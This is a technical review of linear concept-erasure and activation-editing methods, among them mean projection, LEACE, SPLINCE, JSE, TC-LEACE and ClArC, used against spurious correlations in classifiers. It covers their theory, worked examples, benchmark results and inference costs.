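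v = μ − ν, x′ = x − v (v · x) / (v · v)

This is directional ablation with a steering vector, except that the averages include all the pictures, not just the waterbirds. On the GloVe vectors, one such projection did what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. INLP still scored better on some tests of word similarity and gender association. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections to their own, which suggests that INLP's advantage was a side effect of deleting dimensions.

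### Why equal means are enough

*LEACE* (2023) defines linear guardedness as the condition that, for every convex loss, no linear predictor b + w · x has a lower average loss than the best constant. Convex losses include squared error and the cross-entropy used to train classifiers. The paper proves that this condition holds exactly when the covariance between activation and concept is zero.

For a concept with two values, code z as 1 for water and 0 for land, and let p be the share of pictures with water. Then

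Cov(x, z) = p (1 − p) (μ − ν)

so the covariance is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

If the mean activation is the same for water and land backgrounds, then for any linear predictor of the background, some constant prediction does at least as well under a convex loss. Suppose we replace the predictor's output for each picture with its average output over all pictures with the same background. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the average loss. The predictor is linear, so its average output for each background is its output at the mean activation, which is the same for water and land. The replacement is therefore a constant prediction.

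Conversely, suppose no linear predictor beats the best constant. Under cross-entropy that constant gives water the probability p, and no small change to w away from zero can lower the loss. The gradient at w = 0 must then vanish:

E[(p − z) x] = −Cov(x, z) = 0

By this result, a linear edit P guarantees linear guardedness if and only if P v = 0. Mean projection meets this condition. Subtracting a fixed steering vector does not guarantee linear guardedness, because it moves both means by the same amount and leaves the covariance unchanged.

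The guarantee is about average loss, so a linear classifier can still be accurate. Suppose ten land pictures sit at 0 along some direction, while nine water pictures sit at 1 and a tenth at −9. Both groups have a mean of 0, so no linear predictor can achieve lower cross-entropy than a constant, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 backgrounds correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out this sensitivity to outliers and propose replacing the mean with a kind of median, which limits how accurate a linear classifier can be. That median is very slow to compute for long vectors, so they recommend the mean in practice.

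### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

Many edits satisfy P v = 0, including one that sets every activation to zero. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) picks the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average of ‖x′ − x‖². The solution is a formula, so it requires no iterative training:

x′ = x − A⁺ Q A (x − m)

The factors act from right to left:

- x − m subtracts the average activation m.
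- A whitens the result, which means it rescales the activations until every direction has variance one and no two directions are correlated. It is the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ.
- Q keeps only the part that lies along A Cov(x, z), the direction in which whitened activations vary with the concept.
- A⁺ undoes the whitening. It is the inverse of A, or the closest substitute if some directions have no variance.

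What remains is the part of the activation that carries the concept, and LEACE subtracts it from x. With two concept values and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to

x′ = x − v (u · (x − m)) / (u · v), where u = Σ⁻¹ v

Here u is the direction of the best least-squares probe. INLP with this probe measures and removes the concept along u, mean projection does both along v, and LEACE measures along u but removes along v. In the four-picture example, the second entry minus the first equals the background. u · x is proportional to this difference, and LEACE subtracts exactly this difference from the second entry.

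| Picture | Original | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| waterbird on land | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| landbird on water | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| landbird on land | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
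| Mean squared change | | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

One round of INLP changes the activations less than LEACE but fails to remove the background. LEACE makes the smallest change of the edits that succeed, because it keeps the bird's contribution to the second entry. LEACE is an oblique projection that moves points along v onto a plane that is not at right angles to v. Mean projection is orthogonal, so its plane must be at right angles to the direction in which it moves points.

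### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with the label

LEACE minimises the total change without regard to the task. If most waterbirds are on water, the directions in which activations vary with bird and with background overlap, and removing the background takes some of the bird with it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint to prevent this. Their method is SPLINCE, spelled SPLICE in one version of the paper. It makes the smallest change that satisfies two conditions:

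P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

The first is linear guardedness, and the second keeps the covariance with the label exactly as it was. For centred activations, the solution is

P = A⁺ V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ A

where A is again the whitening matrix. The columns of U span all whitened directions at right angles to the concept's direction. The columns of V span the label's whitened direction, together with every direction at right angles to both label and concept. The middle part of the formula therefore moves each whitened activation along the concept's direction until it lands in the space spanned by V, which contains the label's direction. The method only fails if the whitened directions of label and concept coincide, since no edit can then remove one and keep the other.

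To see the difference from LEACE, take the four pictures again, with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, but put 90% of each kind of bird on its usual background. With y and z both coded as 1 or −1, any projection that removes v leaves only one number per picture:

t = y − 0.8 z

The value of t is 0.2 for a waterbird on water, 1.8 for a waterbird on land, −1.8 for a landbird on water and −0.2 for a landbird on land. LEACE turns the activation into (t, t), SPLINCE into (2.78t, 5t) and mean projection into (0.46t, −0.21t). Before the edit, the activation's two entries had covariances of 1 and 1.8 with the label. SPLINCE preserves these covariances, while LEACE reduces both to 0.36.

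### When the choice of projection makes no difference

In this example, SPLINCE's output is a stretched version of LEACE's. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, refitting the final layer without regularisation after either one gives the same predictions. This theorem covers LEACE, SPLINCE and mean projection, since all three remove the direction v.

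The proof shows that activations edited by one projection, P₁, can be translated into those edited by the other, P₂. If P₁ maps two activations to the same point, their difference lies in the removed directions, so P₂ also maps them to the same point. An invertible linear map F therefore exists with F(P₁x) = P₂x for every x. Any final layer fitted to P₁x then has a counterpart for P₂x that gives the same scores, and vice versa. The lowest achievable loss is therefore the same in both cases, and if only one solution attains it, the predictions are the same too.

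Regularisation breaks this equivalence by penalising large weights. The smallest weights that produce a score of 10t from LEACE's output (t, t) are (5, 5), while weights of (0.85, 1.53) are enough to produce the same score from SPLINCE's output. An L2 penalty therefore shrinks the score more after LEACE.

The choice matters even more when the final layer stays frozen, as it does in pure steering. Suppose the frozen layer in the example uses only the second entry. Its score is t after LEACE, 5t after SPLINCE and −0.21t after mean projection. The negative sign after mean projection reverses every prediction.

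Holstege and colleagues saw a milder version of this on biographies labelled with 28 professions. With the last layer frozen, accuracy was 81.1% after both LEACE and SPLINCE but 78.4% after SAL, which is identical to mean projection for two-valued concepts. After refitting, all three scored between 81.5% and 81.6%, although the refitting used some regularisation. In a separate test with two classes, the differences in worst-group accuracy also disappeared when the regularisation penalty was very small.

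The theorem assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, which is not always true. When a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, unregularised logistic regression has no minimum, because larger weights always lower the loss further. Perfect separation is likely in deep feature reweighting, where each activation has more entries than there are images to fit. Regularisation is then necessary, and the choice of projection may matter again.

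### Ablation as a special case of LEACE

The formula for LEACE also shows when ordinary directional ablation is the best possible linear edit. If the activations are already centred and whitened, then m = 0 and Σ is the identity matrix, so u = v and the formula becomes

x′ = x − v (v · x) / (v · v)

which is ablation along the difference of means. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove this as a corollary of the LEACE theorem. Their version of ablation omits the division by v · v, so it assumes a steering vector of length one.

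Because real activations are rarely centred or whitened, ablating the difference of means usually changes them more than necessary, though it still guarantees linear guardedness at the layer where the difference was computed. LEACE also avoids the problem that zero may not be a neutral value, because it subtracts only deviations from the average, leaving the average activation unchanged.

The guarantee also depends on which examples are used to compute the means. Gupta and colleagues computed their steering vector for the Waterbirds dataset within a single class. Ablating a vector computed only from images of waterbirds makes the means for water and land backgrounds equal among waterbirds, but not necessarily among landbirds or in the dataset as a whole.

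### Where the guarantee stops

A concept that is linearly guarded across a whole dataset can still be recoverable within a class. In the 90% example, t averages zero on both water and land, so the background is linearly guarded. But among waterbirds, t is 0.2 on water and 1.8 on land, so a threshold separates the two perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues noted in their work on INLP that gender might still be recoverable among nurses after being removed from the dataset overall. To address this, they trained each probe on a single, randomly chosen profession.

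Guarding a concept within each class matters for shortcuts because worst-group accuracy is measured across backgrounds within a class. On the biographies, a classifier recognised a given profession more often for one gender than for the other. *LEACE* reports that erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised it to 0.158.

Linear guardedness also does not protect against nonlinear predictors. Suppose an entry is 0 for every land picture, 1 for half the water pictures and −1 for the other half. The means are equal, but squaring the entry reveals the background. Such differences are common in practice. On the GloVe vectors, nonlinear classifiers recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP, 81.6% after mean projection and more than 90% after RLACE. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise passing the edited vectors only to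 a linear classifier, such as a network's final layer.

Edits at earlier layers do not meet that condition, because the layers that follow are nonlinear. On Waterbirds, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* found that LEACE can leave information about the concept in the variances and covariances of the activation's entries, and that a predictor using squares and products of those entries can recover it. *LEACE* proposes removing the concept at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations computed with the earlier edits in place. This procedure is called concept scrubbing. Fitting all the edits on the original network would work less well, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. Oblique projections can also lengthen vectors, and in some models repeated edits made the activations grow without limit, a problem the paper solved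 by blending in an orthogonal projection.

Several methods try to remove nonlinear information directly. *MANCE* (2026) describes two of them, IGBP and Obliviator. IGBP repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and edits the activations against it. Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from its input, so it may not fit back into the network. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations similar across concept values, and finds that the concept becomes harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions.

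Results against nonlinear probes are improving. After the edit in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of nonlinear probe recovered gender from biographies only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more often than guessing the more common gender. Other probes might still recover more. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can guarantee protection against all probes without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, because activations could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form.

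## Why does removing a spurious concept damage the task, and can that be avoided?

When most waterbirds are on water, an edit that achieves linear guardedness for the background also removes some of the core feature. A small example shows how much this can harm bird classification.

### A worked example

Let the label y be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let a be 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. For each variable, the two values are equally common, and y and a agree in 95% of the pictures, so E[ya] = 0.9. Suppose the network has separated y and a perfectly, so that the first entry of the activation x is y and the second is a, each with independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.

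A classifier that uses only the first entry is right 99.96% of the time in every group. A least-squares classifier fitted to these activations gives the background some weight and is right 98.9% of the time in the minority groups, so the shortcut lowers accuracy there by about one percentage point.

Now remove the background. The covariance of x with a is (E[ya], E[a²]) = (0.9, 1). A linear score w · x is uncorrelated with a only if 0.9w₁ + w₂ = 0, which leaves a single score, up to scaling:

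t = x₁ − 0.9x₂ = y − 0.9a + noise

The noise in t has a standard deviation of 0.40. In the majority groups, y and 0.9a nearly cancel, so t is on the correct side of zero by only 0.1 on average, and accuracy falls to about 60%. In the minority groups, the average margin is 1.9, and accuracy is almost 100%. The classifier still relies on the background, but in reverse, since water now counts as evidence against a waterbird.

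LEACE, SPLINCE and mean projection all leave multiples of t, so switching between them doesn't help here. The damage grows as the correlation gets stronger, with majority accuracy falling from 93% when E[ya] is 0.5 to 70% when it is 0.8.

Comparing means within a class changes the result. Waterbirds on water average (1, 1) and waterbirds on land average (1, −1), so the difference is (0, 2). Removing that direction leaves the first entry intact, and accuracy returns to 99.96% in every group. However, the representation is no longer linearly guarded. Waterbirds are usually on water, so the type of bird alone still predicts the background 95% of the time.

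### Why a probe uses the core feature even when it need not

In this example, the damage comes from the choice of what to remove, and a better estimate of the covariance would not reduce it. Methods that find the background by training a probe, such as INLP, can also remove information about the bird, because the probe may use the bird to predict the background. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when using the bird does not make the probe more accurate.

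Their lemma assumes that the activation keeps task features and concept features in separate entries, and that the concept features alone predict the concept perfectly. The lemma concerns the probe with the widest margin, which logistic regression approaches on separable data if training continues long enough. This probe will also use the task features if they predict the concept correctly for the examples closest to the boundary. This condition seems likely to hold when most examples come from majority groups.

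Suppose the first entry encodes the bird and the second the background, and the pictures closest to the boundary are (1, 0.5), on water, and (−1, −0.5), on land. The nearest minority pictures are further away, at (1, −1.2) and (−1, 1.2). A probe that uses only the second entry gets all four backgrounds right with a margin of 0.5. A probe with weights (0.35, 1) also gets them all right, with a margin of 0.80, because the bird entry moves the closest pictures away from the boundary. Training therefore favours the second probe.

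INLP then removes the direction (0.35, 1), which changes the first entry from x₁ to 0.89x₁ − 0.31x₂. A classifier that uses only the first entry ignored the background before this step but now depends on it. Kumar and colleagues proved that later rounds cannot undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can shrink the whole activation to zero.

They tested the prediction on "clean" classifiers, which should not have relied on the concept because their training examples all shared one value of it. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. They then kept the classifier frozen and ran INLP on data in which label and concept agreed to varying degrees. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the concept, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60% on tasks with two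 possible answers.

Stopping INLP early is the usual way to limit such damage, but it can leave the classifier more reliant on the spurious concept than before. Kumar and colleagues showed this on synthetic sentences, using sentence length as the concept and detection of number words as the task. When label and concept agreed in 80% of the examples, accuracy first dropped at about the seventh round of removal. By then, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

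These results also undermine amnesic probing, a common test for shortcuts that removes a concept and treats a fall in accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. Here accuracy fell although the model was not using the concept. However, a fall in a frozen classifier's accuracy does not prove that the task information is gone, since refitting the classifier might recover some of it. That objection does not apply to the worked example, because t is the best score that refitting could find.

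Training against an adversary did not solve the problem either. On MultiNLI, it reduced reliance on negation words without eliminating it, and on the other three datasets it made no clear difference. Kumar and colleagues explain this with a second theorem, which states that two representations can be equally hard for the adversary even when one still contains the concept and gives the main classifier a wider margin.

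To measure what remains, they propose a spuriousness score, which compares a classifier's accuracy on minority examples with that of a clean classifier:

ψ = |1 − accuracy on minority examples / clean accuracy on minority examples|

This score does not detect reversed reliance, but worst-group accuracy does. In the worked example, minority accuracy after removal is almost 100% and the clean figure is 99.96%, so ψ is close to zero even though majority accuracy is 60%.

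### Fitting the two directions together

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, tried to stop the probe from borrowing the core feature. Their method, joint subspace estimation (JSE), looks for the background and the bird at the same time and requires their directions to be at right angles:

1. Fit two logistic regressions together, one predicting the background with weights w_a and one predicting the label with weights w_y. Minimise the sum of their losses subject to w_a · w_y = 0.
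2. If w_y passes as a label direction, project it out and return to step 1. Continue until no label direction passes.
3. Test the latest w_a. If it passes as a background direction, remove it from the original activations and start again. If it fails, stop.

JSE removes a background direction only if it passes two statistical tests. The direction must predict the background better than always guessing the more common background, and better than it predicts the label. INLP applies only the first test. In the worked example, both methods could begin by removing the second entry. The first entry still predicts the background 95% of the time, so INLP would remove it too. JSE would keep it because it predicts the label 99.96% of the time.

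Holstege and colleagues compared the methods on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of correlation, and refitted the final layer after each edit. The table gives the results when 90% of the training pictures on each background showed the matching bird:

| Group | No edit | INLP | RLACE | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 98.4 | 71.8 | 57.4 | 61.1 | 91.9 |
| landbird on water | 77.5 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
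| waterbird on land | 72.9 | 92.7 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 89.6 |
| waterbird on water | 92.0 | 79.7 | 75.5 | 78.6 | 88.8 |

*Accuracy, in per cent, averaged over five runs.*

As in the worked example, the three older methods raised accuracy in the minority groups and lowered it in the majority groups. With LEACE, the worst group was landbirds on land, which had been the easiest group for the unedited model. LEACE's worst-group accuracy was about one percentage point above the unedited model's when 60% of the pictures matched, but three points below at 70% and eleven points below at 90%. Erasure did the most harm where the shortcut was strongest. JSE kept accuracy in all four groups between 88% and 92%.

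On CelebA at the same 90%, JSE reached 74.4% on the worst group, compared with 59.6% for LEACE and 55.3% without an edit. On MultiNLI, where the spurious feature was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence, JSE reached only 63.4%, below LEACE's 67.6%. JSE did worst on a minority group, which suggests that it had removed too little, while LEACE had the opposite problem and did worst on the majority groups. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT makes the two concepts overlap.

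They also repeated the test on a BERT model fine-tuned only on pairs without the exclamation marks. They fitted each removal method on data that included the marks, then measured accuracy on data without the correlation. Only JSE did not reduce accuracy. The other methods reduced it more as the correlation in their fitting data rose.

JSE assumes that the label and background directions are at right angles. In a simulation where the angle was 75 degrees, JSE removed a little of the core feature and left a little of the spurious one, but still did better than the alternatives. It also needs enough data to tell two correlated features apart, and it became less accurate when samples were small and the correlation was strong. INLP got worse with more data, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect that the core feature predicts the concept. Unlike LEACE, JSE does not guarantee linear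 guardedness.

### Preserving the covariance with the label

SPLINCE keeps that guarantee and is designed to protect the task by leaving the covariance between activations and label unchanged. Holstege and colleagues tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies used in earlier work on removing gender. The task was to tell professors from other people after removing gender. They built training sets in which "professor" and "male" coincided to different degrees, fine-tuned BERT, applied each projection and refitted the last layer with an L2 penalty. In the test set, being a professor and being male were uncorrelated.

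As the correlation rose, SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL by a growing margin on both average and worst-group accuracy. LEACE and SAL had removed a significant part of the covariance with the label. A second experiment, on toxic comments with language as the concept, gave the same result.

The gain must come from the L2 penalty, since the three methods give identical predictions after refitting without the penalty. SPLINCE cannot restore information that all three methods have removed. In the worked example, no rescaling of t would raise majority accuracy above 60%.

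Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when SPLINCE should beat LEACE, even when the final layer is frozen or regularised. SPLINCE also requires the whitened directions of the label and the concept to be clearly different. When they nearly coincide, preserving the label's direction while removing the concept's can distort the activations considerably.

### Removing the background within each class

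The alternative is to change what the edit removes. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, split the covariance with the concept into two parts. For the worked example, the split is

Cov(x, a) = (0, 0.19) + (0.9, 0.81)

The first part is the average covariance within a class, which reflects the background's own effect on the activations. The second part arises because the label predicts the background. Only the second part is nonzero in the first entry, which encodes the bird, so it accounts for all the damage to the core feature.

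He and colleagues proved that if label and concept are correlated, no edit can remove the concept both overall and within each class while keeping a linear signal about the label. The total covariance between activations and concept is the sum of a within-class part and a between-class part. Linear guardedness sets the total to zero, so if the covariance within each class is also zero, the between-class part must be zero too. That happens only if both classes have the same average activation, which leaves no linear signal about the label. SPLINCE preserves this signal, so it necessarily leaves some linear information about the background within at least one class.

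Their method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), therefore gives up overall guardedness and removes the concept within each class. It uses the LEACE formula but builds the projection from two covariances, one per class:

c₁ = Cov(x, a | y = 1) and c₋₁ = Cov(x, a | y = −1)

TC-LEACE produces one fixed transformation that removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires task and concept labels, but applying it to a new image needs no labels. In the worked example, both covariances point along the second entry, so TC-LEACE removes the background's effect and keeps the bird's.

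He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat one. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

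| What the model predicts | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, better of linear and nonlinear | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of LEACE's damage to the linear classifier, and it made tubes about as hard to detect within a diagnosis as LEACE did. After LEACE, collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to recognise than those without one, the same reversed reliance as in the worked example. The small neural network lost little under either method, so most of the information about the lung remained, but in a form that a linear layer could no longer use.

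TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE depends on a strong correlation between the concept and the task. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them weakly correlated, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the most strongly correlated third of pairs, TC-LEACE recovered about two thirds of the performance that LEACE lost when comparing examples with different values of the concept. In the most weakly correlated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one.

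The method also needs enough examples in every group. Only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung, and about 100 of those were available to estimate a direction in a 768-dimensional space. The method's guarantee is linear and holds exactly only on the data used for fitting. He et al. designed it to protect privacy and did not report worst-group accuracy, so its value against shortcuts is still inferred from the group comparisons.

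Gupta and colleagues also computed their steering vectors within a single class, which may be why ablation raised average accuracy on Waterbirds instead of lowering it.

### Editing only the inputs that need it

Even a well-estimated direction can carry useful information on some images. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, the early work on artefacts in image classifiers, offered two corrections under the name of class artefact compensation (ClArC). The projective version, P-ClArC, edits activations at inference time:

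x′ = x − v (v · (x − m⁻))

Here v is the artefact's direction, scaled to length one, and m⁻ is the average activation of images without the artefact. The edit sets every image's component along v to the average for artefact-free images, so it does not assume that zero is neutral. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, uses v to add the artefact to the activations of images from other classes during fine-tuning. The artefact then stops predicting the label, and the later layers can learn to ignore it. Both versions need an accurate direction, and A-ClArC also needs training data and computing time.

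P-ClArC also makes a stronger assumption, that everything else the network encodes is orthogonal to v. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reactive Model Correction*, using skin lesion images with bright reflections as the artefact. They computed v from pairs of images that were identical except for an added reflection, so v should not encode the diagnosis. Artefact-free images still varied along v, and those with pale skin or white patches had especially high values. These features may matter for the diagnosis, and P-ClArC suppresses them in every image.

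Their remedy, reactive correction (R-ClArC), runs the network once, checks a condition, and repeats part of the computation with the edit only if the condition holds. The condition can be that the model predicts a class associated with the artefact, that a separate classifier detects the artefact, or both. They also suggest checking whether the artefact influenced the prediction, or leaving the decision to an expert, but did not test these options.

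The table shows accuracy on artefact-free images. FunnyBirds is a set of computer-generated birds, and in this version ten background objects appeared in training only with one of the ten classes. The artefacts in the skin lesion images were plasters, marker lines and reflections.

| Dataset | Network | No edit | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunnyBirds | ResNet-18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 |
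| | VGG-16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| | VGG-16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |

*Accuracy on images without artefacts, in per cent.*

Removing ten directions from every image reduced the FunnyBirds classifiers to chance or below, and the reactive version prevented nearly all of that damage. But an edit that rarely runs will do little harm even if it doesn't work, so the images with artefacts are the more important test. When Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every test image of a lesion, R-ClArC with both conditions raised accuracy from 57.9% to 63.0% for EfficientNet-B0 and from 20.1% to 27.4% for VGG-16, but only from 50.1% to 50.3% for ResNet-18. Using the predicted class as the only condition raised accuracy more, to 65.7% for EfficientNet-B0, 47.7% for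 VGG-16 and 59.5% for ResNet-18. The unconditional edit did better still for VGG-16, at 56.8%.

Reactive correction thus needs a condition that identifies the right images and an edit direction that works on them. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors sometimes missed the artefact, and that the edit can still damage valid features in the images it changes. The approach suits plasters and reflections, which are absent from most images. It is harder to apply to Waterbirds, where every image has a background, so there is no artefact-free group to leave unedited.

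## What does each remedy cost, and can it be undone?

Steering requires no training, which is why Gupta and colleagues call it "extremely cheap". It still requires someone to label groups and try out settings, and editing activations adds computation for every new input.

| Remedy | Images that need group labels | Training | Tuning | Added work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group subsampling | training and validation sets | full run on a small subset | several full runs | none |
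| Group DRO | training and validation sets | full run | several full runs | none |
| Just Train Twice | validation set | two full runs | several full runs | none |
| DFR | validation set | last layer only | one penalty strength, on stored activations | none |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | none | last layer only | nothing that requires group labels | none |
| Ablating one direction | training and validation sets | none | one trial per layer | about 0.04% |
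| Switching off autoencoder directions before the last layer | 25 to 200 per group | one autoencoder | share of directions to switch off | one pass through the autoencoder |

*A full run trains the whole network. The 0.04% applies to a ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer.*

### Setting up a remedy

Group DRO takes a lot of compute mainly because of tuning, since every new combination of settings means training the network again. With DFR, the network processes the held-out images once, and every later fit uses the stored activations. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer to 1.2 million images this way in minutes on a single GPU. For a ResNet-50 with two classes, the new layer has 4,098 parameters (2 × 2,048 weights and 2 constants), compared with about 25 million in the whole network.

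Most of the computing in steering goes into choosing the direction. Trying one candidate per layer, as Gupta and colleagues do, takes about 14,400 forward passes for a 12-layer network and the roughly 1,200 validation images of Waterbirds. A training step on one image takes about as much computing as three forward passes, so the search is equivalent to about one epoch of training on the 4,795 training images. DFR needs only the 1,200 forward passes that produce the stored activations. On this dataset, DFR therefore takes less computing to set up than steering, and both take far less than group DRO.

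The labels probably matter more than the computing time, because a person has to provide them. Estimating a steering direction may need few labels. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without using class labels. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels should use them to fit a better model rather than only to tune one. This is a reason not to steer when labels are plentiful, since the images used to choose a steering vector could instead train a new last layer. The argument is weaker when there are only a few dozen labels, because Ahsan and colleagues found that switching off autoencoder directions beat DFR on a ResNet-50 in that setting.

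### Added work at each inference

Ablating a direction r takes two steps per token: computing r · x and subtracting that multiple of r from x. In a ViT-B/16, x has 768 entries, so this takes 2 × 768 = 1,536 multiply-adds. An image has 197 tokens, and Gupta and colleagues ablate at the start and in the middle of each of the 12 layers, which makes 24 places:

1,536 × 197 × 24 ≈ 7.3 million multiply-adds

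A forward pass takes about 17.5 billion, so the edit adds roughly 0.04%.

Autoencoders can require much more computation. Computing the 49,152 coefficients that Joseph and colleagues use takes about 38 million multiply-adds per token. Encoding all 197 tokens at a single layer of a ViT-B/16 would take 7.4 billion, over 40% of the forward pass. Ahsan and colleagues avoid most of this computation by editing only the one activation that enters the last layer.

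Measured delays also depend on the software. Steering usually runs through a hook, a piece of code that the software calls at a chosen point in the network, and each call takes time even if it does little arithmetic. The available timings come from models that generate text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found no measurable slowdown in a language model with 70 billion parameters, although it tested only one request at a time. In *Dr. No* (2026), which steers a model that answers questions about images, an autoencoder added 1% to the running time and half a gibibyte of memory. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measured delays of 0 to 3% for a fixed vector and 5 to 51% for autoencoders. The largest delay occurred in a model whose individual steps were fast, so the autoencoder took up a larger share of the time. Small image classifiers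 are also fast, so hooks may slow them by more than the added arithmetic alone would.

Some newer methods compute a separate edit for each input instead of using a fixed vector. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that one of these methods made the initial processing of a prompt more than three times slower.

### Folding an edit into the weights

One can avoid the extra work by changing the weights so that the network never produces the unwanted component. The simplest case is the final layer, where the scores are W x. Ablating r first gives W(I − rrᵀ)x, where I is the identity matrix and rrᵀ is the matrix that keeps only the component along r. Replacing W with

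W′ = W(I − rrᵀ)

has exactly the same effect. LEACE and fixed steering vectors fold in similarly, with a change to the layer's constants.

Ablating a direction at the final layer is therefore equivalent to changing the last layer's weights, and DFR could have found the same weights. DFR searches over all possible weights, while ablation only removes one direction from the existing ones. DFR should do at least as well as ablation when there are many group-labelled images, but ablation is less likely to overfit when there are few.

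At earlier layers, the edit goes on the other side of the matrix. Each block of a transformer adds its output to the activation, so after several blocks

x = x₀ + W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + …

where x₀ is the initial embedding and hₖ is what block k computes before its output matrix Wₖ. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) describes replacing every such matrix with

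W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

Each block then adds nothing along r. If we treat x₀ and the blocks' constants the same way, the sum also has no component along r, so a hook that ablates r would change nothing.

Normalisation layers can make folding inexact. They rescale an activation to a standard size and then multiply each entry by a learned factor. In a ViT, they act on the copy of x that a block reads and don't change the running sum, so folding is exact. In BERT, they act on the sum and can bring back the removed direction. For example, (1, −1) has no component along (1, 1), but factors of 2 and 1 turn it into (2, −1), which has one. A hook placed after the normalisation would remove that component, but the folded weights would not.

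Normalisation also matters when someone edits only one block. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that removing a direction from an attention head's output matrix deletes only one term from what that head adds. But the next normalisation layer takes the changed sum as input, so the block after it computes something different too. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, a simple model that ignored this interaction predicted the edited network's behaviour less well when the interaction was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 edits). Anyone who folds a partial edit into the weights should therefore measure worst-group accuracy again.

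Some edits cannot be folded into the model's weights. Gupta and colleagues' "full" ablation removes a different direction for each token, but all tokens share the same weights. Conditional corrections and autoencoder edits also depend on the input in ways that a fixed matrix cannot reproduce.

### Editing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, make a much smaller permanent change, to one last-layer weight per class:

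1. Copy the network, freeze everything except the last layer, and train that layer to predict the spurious feature.
2. Score each of the copy's last-layer weights by how strongly its activations and gradients are associated with the spurious feature, and pick the highest.
3. Change the corresponding weight w in the original network.

If ‖w_c‖² is the sum of the squared weights for class c, the new value is

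w′ = −ρ (‖w_c‖² − w² + 1) / w + (1 − ρ) w

The strength ρ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which puts the new decision boundary at right angles to the old one. If w is 0.05 and the squared weights add up to 1, the new weight is about −40 at full strength and about −4 at ρ = 0.1. The edit gives one entry of the activation a large negative weight, which may be how a single weight can offset background evidence spread over many entries.

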